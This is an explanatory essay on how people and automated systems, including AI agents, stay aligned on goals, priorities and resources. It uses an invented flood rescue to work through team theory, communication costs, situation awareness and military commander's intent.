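# Keeping goals and priorities aligned between human and automated decision-makers

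## What must people and machines share in order to decide separately?

Many organisations now split their decisions between people and automated systems. Airline crews work with autopilots, dispatchers with routing software, and office staff with AI agents (programs built on language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). Each of these people and systems is a decision-maker, which means a person or automated system that chooses actions on behalf of the organisation within limits that others set. An organisation in which people make some decisions and delegate others to machines is a human-autonomy organisation. Its decision-makers often sit in different places, work at different speeds and go a long time without consulting one another. This works while they all serve the same goals. When the goals change or resources run short, every decision-maker whose actions depend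 on the change has to learn of it, or their actions will no longer be coordinated.

The problem is older than computers. Armies faced it when battlefields grew too large for a general to see across, and economists faced it when they debated central planning. Designers of aircraft automation and robots took it up later, borrowing much of their vocabulary from the study of ordinary conversation.

### A flood on two banks

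An invented case illustrates that vocabulary. A river floods a town on both its banks. A coordinator in the town hall sets the priorities and shares out crews, fuel and equipment. A boat commander directs the rescue boats from the water. A computer program, the drone planner, chooses which streets the drones search and in what order, and sends the boats the position of anyone the drones find. In the morning the coordinator makes the south bank the main effort because the houses there stand lowest. Early in the afternoon a flood wall on the north bank starts to leak, and the coordinator moves the main effort north.

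The boat commander hears this on the radio and takes the boats across. Nobody changes the drone planner's settings, so it keeps searching the south bank. It searches well and finds people on roofs, but no boat is coming to fetch them. Meanwhile, the boats move through the northern streets with no drones ahead of them. This is an example of divergence, in which decision-makers act on different goals, priorities or facts, whether or not they know it.

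The word "goals" covers several distinct things here. One is intent, which is the result that the coordinator wants and the reason for it. *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), an essay for army officers published by From the Green Notebook, quotes the US Army's definition, under which a commander's intent should let subordinates pursue the result without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". People easily leave out the reason. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) criticizes the prompts that people write for AI systems because they often leave implicit why a requirement matters. In the flood, a boat commander who knows only that the deadline is nightfall cannot tell that it has moved when the forecast changes. The commander also needs to know that the deadline is nightfall because the river is expected to peak then.

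Priority is the weight given to one goal against another when the rescuers cannot fully serve both. A plan is a set of steps, resources are what the steps use up or depend on, and facts are the state of the world. Any of the five can become stale, meaning it was correct when someone recorded it but events have since made it wrong, while the other four remain correct.

| | In the flood | How it goes out of date on its own |
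|---|---|---|
| Intent | Bring out everyone who cannot leave unaided before the river peaks | Engineers upstream manage to hold the water back, and supplying people at home becomes the safer aim |
| Priority | South bank before north | The north flood wall leaks; the aim is unchanged but the order flips |
| Plan | Launch the boats from the ramp by the bridge | The ramp goes under water |
| Resource | The boats on the coordinator's list | A boat hits a submerged car and loses its engine, and the list still shows it as ready |
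| Fact | A family is on the roof of a certain house | A neighbour with a canoe has already taken them off |

Emergency services have a term for the resource problem. *NIMS Basic* (2006), a guide from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, defines "out-of-service resources" as crews, equipment or facilities that are assigned to an incident but unable to function. A list that records only assignments would show them as available.

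A change in intent (including the priorities that follow from it) or in resources is significant if it would alter the best action of at least one other decision-maker. Not every such change needs to be sent to everyone. The dead engine is significant for the drone planner if that boat was on its way to people the drones had found, but probably not if the boat was a spare.

### Why one person does not decide everything

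The coordinator could prevent divergence by making every decision in the town hall, but this would make the rescue very slow, and some decisions cannot wait for a person at all. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the U.S. Air Force chief scientist's office on how airmen should work with autonomous systems, gives the example of cyber-attacks, where defences may have to react in milliseconds. It also notes that the delay in remotely controlling an aircraft can reach two seconds or more. The Air Force expects machines to act for themselves where jamming makes the radio link unreliable. Floods can also cut communications by knocking out phone masts, so a drone that meets a power line while out of contact needs some way of deciding what to do.

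Local knowledge is another reason to decide separately. In a 1945 essay reprinted by Econlib, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it, or take an active part in them. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a publisher's page on the US Army's command doctrine, notes that when a route becomes impassable or a unit uses up its supplies faster than expected, the leader on the ground usually learns of it first.

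Every commander also has limited attention. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, observed in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that military staffs were matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, which took a lot of time and manpower. The Board thought planning software was well suited to such work.

Hayek also recognised that the "man on the spot" cannot decide solely on his limited but intimate knowledge of his own surroundings, a problem that Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* presents as his dilemma. The boat commander on a southern street full of people waving from windows cannot see a leak in the north wall. If the boats and drones are to make their own decisions, they also need some knowledge of the whole situation.

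### Autonomy as delegation

The Defense Science Board's working definition of autonomy covers any capability that people delegate to a machine. The board wanted to dispel the image of an autonomous machine as one that does as it pleases. On its view, people supervise every such system at some level, and the software contains the limits of what they have delegated. Autonomy then describes an arrangement between people and a computer, and it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a drone is without asking what it is doing and for whom.

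The Board rejected "levels of autonomy", the scales that run from full human control to full machine control, because a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at the same time, and each can divide the work between people and machines differently. A rescue drone may choose its own route but wait for a person to approve the drop of a life raft. It is then at two levels at once, so a single number for the whole drone would mislead anyone who relied on it.

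The Board proposed replacing the scales with three views of a system, one of which it called the cognitive echelon view. An echelon is a level of an organisation, from the one that sets overall aims to the one that acts on the spot. At the lowest echelon, the operator of a vehicle or sensor controls movement, cameras and communications. A section or team leader plans, replans and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the whole situation, chooses a course of action and prepares for contingencies. At every echelon, a person, a computer or both together can perform a given function.

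The flood case fits this fairly well. Boat pilots and the drones' autopilots work at the lowest echelon and the coordinator at the highest. The boat commander and the drone planner do the same kind of job in the middle, and neither has authority over the other. Only the coordinator has authority over both, and the coordinator is busy. The Board held that more autonomy for the parts makes coordination across echelons more important, and the two-bank muddle shows why. If the drone had needed a human pilot, that pilot might have heard the radio.

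The Board assumes that designers set the limits of the delegation and that those limits then stay fixed, which may be out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this assumption is weaker for AI agents, because a model update, a changed system prompt, a new tool or accumulated memory can alter how the "same" agent weighs its objectives from one session to the next. The article is a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own, but these changes are a normal part of how companies run such products, so a person may have to check what an agent is currently aiming at even when nobody has deliberately given it a new aim.

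### Four things to keep aligned

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* names four things that a person and an autonomous system must keep aligned as they pass work back and forth. The first is goals, which it illustrates with an aircraft coming in to land. The pilot decides on a go-around, breaking off the landing to climb away, while the automation continues the landing. Both may have identical readings of height, speed and distance to the runway but different goals for what the aircraft should do next. Real crews have fought their automation in similar ways. In the flood, the same conflict is slower and much easier to miss, because boats and drones have no shared controls through which anyone could feel it.

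The second is the allocation of functions, or who is doing what at the moment. If the coordinator lets the drone planner direct two of the boats for an hour, the boat commander has to know that those boats are gone and when they will come back. The third is decisions. If the boat commander chooses to work upstream from the bridge, the drone planner needs that choice as an input, or the drones may start from the other end. The fourth is the alignment of tasks, where each party keeps track of what the other has done and how well it worked. For example, a drone may mark a house as searched when its camera could not see into the attic, and a boat commander who reads "searched" as "empty" could leave someone behind.

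This list comes from a design vision, and no experiment supports it. The chief scientist's office also states that its views are not necessarily official policy. One merit of the list as a checklist is that its items support each other. For example, if the drone planner posts its decisions where the boat commander can read them, the commander can see within minutes that the next search area is on the south bank and that their goals don't match.

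### Situation awareness and common ground

To stay aligned on those four matters, the parties need compatible pictures of what is happening. The usual term is situation awareness. In 1988 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it at three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means for the goals, and projecting what comes next. The boat commander perceives that water has covered the north quay, understands that the road to the clinic is impassable, and projects that within the hour the boats will no longer fit under the bridge.

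*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguishes two kinds of situation awareness in a group. Team situation awareness means that each member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared situation awareness means that members have the same picture of whatever their jobs have in common. The boat commander needs to know the strength of the current and the drone planner needs to know the charge in each battery, and neither has much use for the other's figures, but both need to have the same bank marked as first.

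The review cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count comes from a meta-analysis by Endsley herself, who was also the chief scientist behind *Autonomous Horizons*. These sources agree, but they are less independent than they look.

People and programs can easily form different pictures of the same situation. The U.S. Air Force pointed out that even two people in one room, reading the same screens, may interpret them differently because their goals and assumptions differ. A program and a person also work from different inputs. The drone planner uses infrared images, while the boat commander hears shouting. The Air Force's remedy is for each side to share its interpretation and forecast along with the raw data. That might not be enough, since Lou and colleagues note that two parties can share all the facts and still diverge because they accept different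 risks or rank their objectives differently.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that parties to joint work share and rely on each other to hold. The idea comes from the study of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) used the example of two pianists, who need a great deal of shared information to settle on the same Mozart duet and to match their entrances, loudness and tempo. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to teams and automation in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They departed from the everyday sense of the phrase by defining common ground as a process of testing, updating and repairing what the parties think each other understands, so people whose knowledge matches at one moment can still lose common ground later.

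Shared background also makes short messages work. When the coordinator radios "main effort north", the boat commander knows to keep one boat in the south for emergencies, as in every exercise they have run together, and to skip the school, since both of them heard at noon that a crew had cleared it. The drone planner lacks this background, so somebody has to enter the reserve, the cleared school and the new weights, and then check what the drones do.

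The National Academies treat common ground as roughly the same thing as shared situation awareness, and report that some researchers find common ground hard to apply and see too few ways to measure it. The point about measurement is fair, but I would keep the two concepts separate.

A test of situation awareness can show that the coordinator and the boat commander each believe the north bank comes first, but not whether either can count on the other to believe it. This matters because people base their actions on what they can count on.

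### Observability, predictability and directability

How much the parties need to share depends on how much their actions depend on each other. Klein and colleagues distinguish joint work, in which what each party does depends on what the other does, from parallel work, such as two authors each writing half a paper and then combining the halves. The boats go where the drones find people, so the two need to share a good deal. If the drones were photographing damage for insurers instead, they would need to share little with the boats beyond the airspace.

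In *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use the dependencies between the parties to determine what is relevant. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work fails if they are not met. After dark, for example, the boats cannot find anyone without the drones' infrared cameras. Others are soft, such as a boat's reliance on a drone to warn it of floating timber on its route. The boat could manage without the warning, but the rescue goes better with it. The designer uses these dependencies to work out three requirements, each of which applies in both directions.

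Observability means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. In the flood, the drone planner's display shows the boat commander which bank the drones are searching and under which priorities. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on it when choosing their own actions. The boats always sweep upstream from the bridge, for example, so the drones can scout the next street. Directability means that one party can change another's actions as conditions and priorities change. When the coordinator raises the weight on the north bank, the drones turn round. Warnings and suggestions count as well as orders, so the planner directs the coordinator when its low-battery alert prompts the coordinator to send spares.

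Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough of each quality to support the work, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. On the afternoon of the flood, the drones were predictable and their routes may well have been on a screen in the town hall, but the failure was in directing them. How hard it would have been to redirect them depends on the form in which the planner takes instructions. If it accepts only lists of streets, someone has to rebuild the whole search by hand, whereas a planner that accepts goals needs one new setting. The U.S. Air Force expects control by goals to lighten the operator's workload, but warns that people who queue up long sequences of tasks for a machine lose track of what it is doing. An operator who directs by goals therefore needs a fuller display of what the machine is doing now and will do next.

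## When do different priorities do harm, and when are they useful?

In the flood, the coordinator's new priority reached the boats but not the drones. Keeping everyone in an organisation working to the same current priorities makes sense for some kinds of work but not for others. It depends on how closely the decision-makers' actions must fit together and how much effort it takes to keep everyone informed. Economists have had a way of working this out since the 1950s.

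### Teams with one payoff

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the economic study of teams with a deliberately simple form of organisation. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Such a team goes wrong because of what its members know and how they respond to it, so a difference in priorities reflects a difference in information. For example, the boat commander puts the north bank first because of a radio call, while the drone planner's settings still date from the morning. Real rescue services also compete for budgets and credit, which team theory leaves out.

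*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) sets out the general problem. At the start, nobody knows certain facts, but everyone knows how likely each possibility is. Each member then learns something and makes the decisions assigned to them. The designer must choose in advance a rule that tells each member how to act on what they learn, so that the team does as well as possible on average. A rule can use only the information its member has, so a drone planner that can't learn about the wall can't follow the rule "go north if the wall leaks".

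Messages let decision rules use more information. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) define the value of communication as the best average payoff with the messages minus the best average payoff without them. A message is worth sending if the gain from better joint action exceeds the cost of sending it.

Sometimes a team needs to communicate very little. Arrow studied managers who each control one resource, know only their own supply, and divide it between a joint product and a less valuable use. In an invented flood example, a joint rescue takes one boat-hour and one drone-hour. The commander knows only how many boat-hours are available, and the planner knows only how many drone-hours are. Each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. An hour spent on other work, such as carrying sandbags or photographing damage, is worth 0.3 of a rescue.

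If the two exchange figures, both commit the smaller one, and the day's work is worth 4.33 rescues on average. If they cannot talk, Arrow proved that each should commit its available hours up to a fixed ceiling and use the rest elsewhere. Here the ceiling is 4 hours, and the average is 3.69. Exchanging figures therefore adds 0.64 of a rescue, and they should not do it if it loses more than that. The ceiling has to be the same for both, because any hours one side commits above the other's ceiling are always wasted. So the two need to agree on the ceiling beforehand, but everything else they know can differ.

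### The flood with numbers

The same reasoning applies to the coordinator's change of priority. Suppose the boats cannot find people without the drones and the drones cannot carry anyone, so they can rescue people only if they work at the same site. After the north wall starts to leak, working together is worth 10 in the north and 4 in the south. If they split, the result is worth 0.

If neither hears of the leak, they stay in the south and earn 4. If both hear, they earn 10. If only the commander hears and takes the boats north, they earn nothing, which is worse than if the news had never gone out. (The trading firm Knight Capital suffered a real partial update in 2012, when new software reached most of its servers but not all.)

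A commander who has heard the news may be unsure whether the planner has heard it too. If *p* is the probability that it has, going north is worth 10*p* on average, since it has value only if the drones go too, and staying south is worth 4(1 − *p*). Going north is better when 10*p* exceeds 4(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Above that threshold, the commander should go north even if the planner probably hasn't heard, because the north is worth so much more.

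Going north can be the right choice and still leave the town worse off than if there had been no news. At *p* = 0.3 the commander should go north, but the average result is only 3, whereas the boats and drones would have achieved 4 without the news. The news improves the average result only when *p* is above 0.4. The commander could ask for confirmation, though confirming receipt has its own difficulties.

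Partial news does no harm in a version of this example where each unit is useful without the other. The boats can find people by listening for shouts, and the drones can drop life jackets and guide fire crews to the stranded. Each unit is worth 5 in the north and 2 in the south, wherever the other one is. If only the commander hears the news, the units split up and are worth 7 in total, compared with 4 if nobody had heard.

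The two can also get in each other's way. Suppose the north bank has only a few flooded streets, so the first unit there is worth 5 and the second adds only 1. In the south, the first unit is worth 2 and the second also adds 1.

| | Nobody hears (both south) | One hears (split) | Both hear (both north) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit needs the other | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Each unit adds value alone | 4 | 7 | 10 |
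| A second unit at a site adds little | 3 | 7 | 6 |

In the bottom row, telling the second party lowers the result from 7 to 6 if both obey "north first". The coordinator does best to send one unit north and tell the other to stay. The boats and drones then have different priorities on purpose, because they are dividing the work toward a shared goal.

The top two rows both begin at 4 and end at 10, so a fully informed team gains 6 in either case. They differ only while part of the team is still uninformed. When actions depend on each other, an organisation should hold back a change until it can deliver it to everyone concerned. Otherwise, it can let the news spread at any speed.

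### Which changes are significant

A message that changes no one's actions adds nothing to the payoff, so sending it is wasteful if it uses any resources. A change therefore counts as significant only if it would alter someone else's best action.

This test can fail when each unit needs the other. In that version of the rescue, the commander might ask whether the leak changes what the boats should do, assuming that the drones stay put. It doesn't, because boats alone in the north earn 0 and boats in the south earn 4. The drone planner's operator could ask the same question about the drones and get the same answer. Both would dismiss the leak as insignificant, although moving together would raise the result from 4 to 10. Somebody has to ask what the best *joint* action is, and in the flood only the coordinator is in a position to do so. In the version where each unit adds value alone, the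 north is better for either unit whatever the other does, so the commander and the operator can judge for themselves.

A message that passes the test is worth sending only if the gain also outweighs the time and effort of sending it. If the boats are going north anyway, a message to the planner saves the whole 10 if the planner has not already heard, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the planner has already heard, the message is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. When *p* is 90%, that is only 1, and the coordinator may have something better to do with the time.

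### Why nobody computes the perfect arrangement

A designer could in principle work out the best rule for every member in every situation, but doing so is extremely hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) proved this for a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to each agent, the probability that any combination of actions will lead from one state to another, and one reward for the whole team. At each step, every agent makes its own observation, which may show only part of the state. The task is to find a policy for each agent so that the team's total reward over a fixed number of steps reaches a given target.

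The task is large because a policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. With two possible observations at each step, three steps produce 14 such sequences. If there are two possible actions, one agent has 16,384 possible policies, and two agents have about 268 million combinations of policies. With five steps, there are 62 sequences, and a single agent has more than four quintillion possible policies.

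Clever methods can avoid checking every combination, so a large number of combinations doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the work grows with the size of the problem. For one decision-maker who sees the whole state, the time grows as a power of the size, which computers can often manage. If that decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem is in a harder class, PSPACE, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents who each see something different, the problem is complete for the class NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues point out that no method can solve every problem of this kind in time that grows as a power of its size, and that the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential).

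The proof uses a tiling puzzle to show why the problem is hard. Two agents are given a huge square floor, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may be adjacent. Each agent sees the position of one randomly chosen square and picks a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break the rules, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Because each choice has to fit whichever square the other agent might see, the agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct pattern for the entire floor, and finding such a pattern is hard.

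A single decision-maker can summarize all past observations as one set of probabilities about the state of the world and act on it. Two agents with different observations don't share such a set, which makes their problem much harder. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 survey of links between game theory and machine learning, calls this added difficulty "the price of the absence of a common belief state".

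If the agents could make every observation public, their problem would reduce to that of a single decision-maker, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also notes.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that when messages carry no penalty, a team can do no better than to have everyone report everything they observe. Members can always ignore extra information, so having it never lowers the best attainable result. This is the best case for telling everyone everything, and it holds only if sending, reading and thinking take no time or effort. Once messages carry a penalty, the worst cases are as hard to solve as they were without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem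 they studied.

They also found much easier classes of problem. In some, no agent's actions disturb another's surroundings or observations, and for certain goals their algorithms find the best plan in polynomial time. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard even when a team acts only once, which means that nobody knows a fast, exact method for all large cases. An early result of Radner's covers an exception. When the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and costs rise with the square of the error, simple linear rules are the best possible.

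Organisations therefore make do with approximations, such as a shared list of priorities. Instead of following a plan for every possible history, each member applies the same ranking to whatever situation arises.

### When a message is worth its price

Pynadath and Tambe also tested simple rules for deciding when to communicate. In their simulation, two helicopters cross enemy territory with a radar somewhere on the route. The transport has to fly low and slowly until its armed escort destroys the radar. The escort then has to decide whether to report this, since the transport may have noticed anyway. They varied both the transport's ability to notice and the penalty for sending a message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured how much worse each rule performed than a benchmark that evaluated the decision separately in each situation.

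An escort that always reported lost 0.161 on average, and one that never reported lost 0.160. The always-report rule comes from theories of joint commitment, under which whoever learns that a shared goal is finished must tell the others. A more selective program, STEAM, did much better, losing 0.063 or 0.083 depending on how much harm it assumed a mix-up would do. These averages give equal weight to every combination of message burden and the transport's chance of noticing without a message. No real mission would do so, so we can infer little about any particular radio network from the near tie between always and never reporting. Always reporting did worst where messages were a heavy burden and the transport would probably have noticed anyway, and never reporting did worst in the opposite conditions.

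STEAM sends a message if the probability of a mix-up multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the loss from sending the message. The same calculation applies to the flood example. With the boats heading north, the probability of a mix-up is 1 − *p*. The loss is 10 when each unit needs the other but only 3 when each unit adds value alone, so in the second case the coordinator should accept less loss to prevent a mix-up.

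STEAM's weakness was that, for a given message penalty and visibility, it either always sent the message or never did. The benchmark also took account of how far the transport still had to fly, and found a message worth sending early in the journey even when the penalty was high. Under the best policy, when the transport had a good chance of noticing that the radar had been destroyed, the escort waited one step after destroying it and sent the message only if the transport was still flying slowly. This strategy came from the computer's search through the possible policies, and nobody had programmed it.

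The coordinator in the flood could do the same by changing the drone planner's settings, watching the drones on the map for a few minutes, and calling the operator only if they fail to turn north. This requires a display that shows where the drones are heading. It also takes time, and when a split in priorities means total failure, a few minutes may be too long. The helicopter model is also easier than a real flood because its messages always arrive instantly and intact.

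### What coordination costs

These models represent the burden of a message as a number, but in a working organisation much of that burden is the attention it takes from people. DeKoven and Murphy, in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* (2006), describe software for soldiers who direct several robots at once. They warn that making the robots more autonomous can increase the operator's mental workload, and that team members must know what *not* to show one another, to avoid overwhelming their partners. This qualifies the proof that extra information never hurts, because a computer in a model can ignore a useless report without effort, while a boat commander has to listen to it first.

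The Defense Science Board listed this problem as one of five trade-offs that designers make, often without noticing, when they add autonomy to a system. It compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and warned that neglecting any of the five trade-offs could burst the balloon.

| Trade-off | What designers balance | What can go wrong | In the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against the ability to adapt | The system becomes brittle | A search pattern tuned for still air fails when the wind rises |
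| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system stays locked into a wrong plan | The drones finish the south bank because nothing checks whether the boats are still there |
| Impact | Central against distributed action | Coordination becomes expensive | Boats wait for the town hall to approve each move |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | Data overload slows decisions | The coordinator watches a dozen video feeds and misses the river gauge |
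| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down | The commander uses all the fuel by dusk and leaves none for the night |

Keeping everyone synchronised affects several of these at once. It helps with plans, because a system that receives the current intent can check whether its plan still serves it. It can make matters worse for impact and perspectives. The Board reports that extra data from the Predator, an American military drone, increased the number of analysts needed to sort through it by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It also reports that planners had expected about 20 continuous drone patrols but commanders came to want 85, and that it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. These figures come from one period of war and do not measure the resources that synchronising takes, but they illustrate how an organisation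 can collect far more data than it manages to pass on.

One remedy is to send less information. Groves and Radner modelled a resource manager who divides a scarce supply among many enterprises, each of which knows its own production conditions. They compared four arrangements: no communication, a single exchange of short messages, full reports from the enterprises to the manager, and complete communication among everybody. In the single exchange, the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. This worked exactly as well as full reports, because the quantity contained all the information the manager needed about each enterprise. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss from not having complete communication shrank towards zero.

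The result depends on restrictive assumptions, including a quadratic formula for output and local conditions that vary independently. The second assumption would fail in the flood, because the same rain would hit many districts. The idea still applies. A drone planner that needs batteries could report how much it would gain from one more, and the coordinator would not need to know every drone's charge level.

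Coordination can also worsen the performance of AI agents. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) credits Google Research with a comparison of 180 arrangements of agents, in which working together improved performance by up to 80.9% on tasks that divide into parallel parts and worsened it by 39% to 70% on tasks that require sequential reasoning. This pattern would fit if each hand-off gives the agents another chance to diverge, since parallel parts need few hand-offs, while a chain of reasoning needs one wherever a different agent takes over. The comparison dates from April 2026 at the latest, so newer models may do better.

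### Disagreement as a check on error

The example so far has assumed that the leak is real. If the coordinator has misread a report and the north wall is sound, a well-synchronised organisation will send every boat and drone to the wrong bank at once, while a slower, less organised one would send only some of them.

In the rescue where each unit adds value alone, suppose the values are reversed when there is no leak, so that each unit is worth 5 in the south and 2 in the north. If both units obey the report and go north, the result is 10 when the report is true and 4 when it is false. If one goes north and the other stays in the south, the result is 7 either way. On average, splitting the units never beats the better of sending both north or keeping both south. But it avoids the worst result and gives a chance to discover a false report, since drones that stay in the south will see people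 there who still need help. When each unit needs the other, a split is worth 0 whether the report is true or false, so the coordinator should check the report before passing it on.

Disagreement helps only if someone notices it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines error amplification as the error rate of a team of AI agents divided by that of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates how this ratio depends on checking when each agent handles a separate part of a task and any uncaught error ruins the whole. Without checking, a team of ten agents that each go wrong 5% of the time fails about 40% of the time, eight times as often as one agent. If a central agent sees all the outputs and catches three in four errors, the team fails about 12% of the time. The same paper cites measured amplification of 17.2 for agents working independently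 and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all the agents receive the same wrong instruction, they will agree with each other, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. This is a good reason to let some decision-makers form their own view of the facts even when they all serve the same goal. If the drone planner marks a house as empty but the boat commander hears someone shouting inside, the mismatch is more useful than either report alone. An organisation that automatically overwrote one report with the other would lose that information.

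Leaving different *goals* in place as a safeguard is harder to defend. A drone planner that keeps searching the south because its settings are out of date might happen to expose a false alarm in the north, but nobody could rely on that. A coordinator who wants a second look at the south can order one, and the plans for both the boats and the drones can then account for it.

### How much must everyone hold in common?

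Human-factors researchers have debated a similar question about how much of the same picture teammates need. The National Academies follow Mica Endsley's account, which calls for a shared picture only where jobs overlap. In their review's example, an air operations officer needs to know how a storm will affect flight patterns, while an army officer needs to know how it will affect troop positions and supply vehicles. The review recommends displays that fit each role but let users switch on a view of what the same event means for someone else, so that the information is available without constantly being in the way.

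In the 2000s, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues developed a rival account called distributed situation awareness. They treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In the flood, some of it would be in the coordinator's head, some on the boat commander's chart and some in the drone planner's settings. They argue that two people with different jobs never hold quite the same picture, even when they look at the same screen, because each uses it for a different purpose. Their pictures need to be compatible, and each party has to get the right information when it is needed. Endsley has replied that shared awareness never meant everyone knowing everything, and that a chart or a database can hold data but cannot understand it.

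The two accounts are closer than they seem from the argument, since both reject giving everyone the same complete picture. Where the pictures overlap, Endsley asks for consistency, while Stanton and Salmon expect compatibility at most. After a failure, an investigator following Endsley would ask what the boat commander and the planner's operator each understood, while one following Stanton and Salmon would trace the message that should have gone from the town hall to the planner's settings. The second approach seems more practical for a program that acts on whatever its settings contain.

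The flood payoffs suggest where compatibility is enough. The rescue will work even if the commander thinks of the north bank as a set of landing points and the planner represents it as a grid of search cells. But if each unit needs the other, the commander and planner must rank the same bank first, because a mismatch there reduces the payoff to zero. If each unit adds value alone, they can rank different banks first for a while with only a modest loss.

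Experiments have not yet settled how much people and AI systems need to share. The National Academies cite several studies in which shared awareness predicted how well teams performed, but designers cannot determine from that correlation how much is enough. In 2022 the Academies listed how much shared awareness teams need with AI systems as an open research question. They expected the answer to vary with the task, the make-up of the team and the difference in speed between the people and the machines.

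## How reliably is intent passed from one decision-maker to another?

Knowing how well people act on each other's intent helps in judging how well a machine acts on a person's. Armies are useful to study because they write intent into their orders, teach officers how to do it, and have occasionally tested whether subordinates understand it. In their approach, called mission command, a senior officer states the intended result and the reason for it, and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

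Prussian reformers developed the idea in the nineteenth century in response to Napoleon's way of waging war. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009) retells a story about a Prussian major who excused a tactical mistake by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when to disobey. The US Army wrote commander's intent into its doctrine only in 1982, after a decade of centralising many decisions.

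### What an intent statement contains

A statement of commander's intent is a short passage in a written order. Under the US Army's 1993 field manual, it had to give the operation's purpose and end state, and officers two levels down had to understand it. The manual also warned commanders not to use it to summarise the plan, because a method suits only the circumstances its author had in mind. For example, if a boat commander is ordered to launch from the ramp by the bridge and the ramp floods, an intent statement that only repeats the plan won't help the commander decide what to do instead.

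Subordinates need the commander's intent statement only when something happens that the plan did not cover. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and professor of behavioural sciences at West Point, pointed out that they therefore have to apply the statement in a different situation from the one the commander had in mind when writing it.

In the early 1990s, Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed 35 intent statements from exercises at the US National Training Center and sorted their contents into seven categories. An Australian researcher, P.J. Murphy, later split one category in two and asked 76 army officers to rate the importance of the resulting eight. The table below shows Stewart's comparison of the results, with 1 as the highest rank. The American ranks depend on his assumption that the categories officers included most often were the ones they thought most important.

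| Component | In the flood | Rank in US statements | Rank among Australian officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Bring out everyone on the north bank who cannot leave unaided | 1 (tie) | 1 |
| Picture of the outcome | By nightfall the marked streets are empty and the boats are on high ground | 1 (tie) | 2 |
| Purpose (higher goals) | The county needs the town clear before the river peaks | 7 | 3 |
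| Sequence of the plan | Start at the flood wall and work uphill | 3 | 4 |
| Key decisions | When to stop searching and pull the boats back | 6 | 5 |
| Constraints | No boat goes under the bridge after dark | 5 | 6 |
| Reason for the plan | The streets by the wall will flood first | 4 | 7 |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | People left on a levee without shelter | 8 | 8 |

Only 8 of the 35 American statements mentioned the higher goals that the mission served, while more than a third of the content described the plan, which was already elsewhere in the order. This may be partly because the exercises did not simulate the higher headquarters whose goals the officers would have passed on. The two studies also measured different things, since the Australians reported what they valued, while Klein analysed what American officers had written. People often write worse orders than they would recommend.

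Length varied widely too. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reports that Klein also collected 97 statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words. *Short Bursts*, an article on Canadian Army orders, criticizes intent statements for often being wordy, full of adjectives and repetitive about the plan.

Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of his intent statements but had filled a long one with instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander asked what his battalion's mission was, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him which task came first and that another unit could not get through unless the battalion did it properly. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably clearer than the written statement.

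### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

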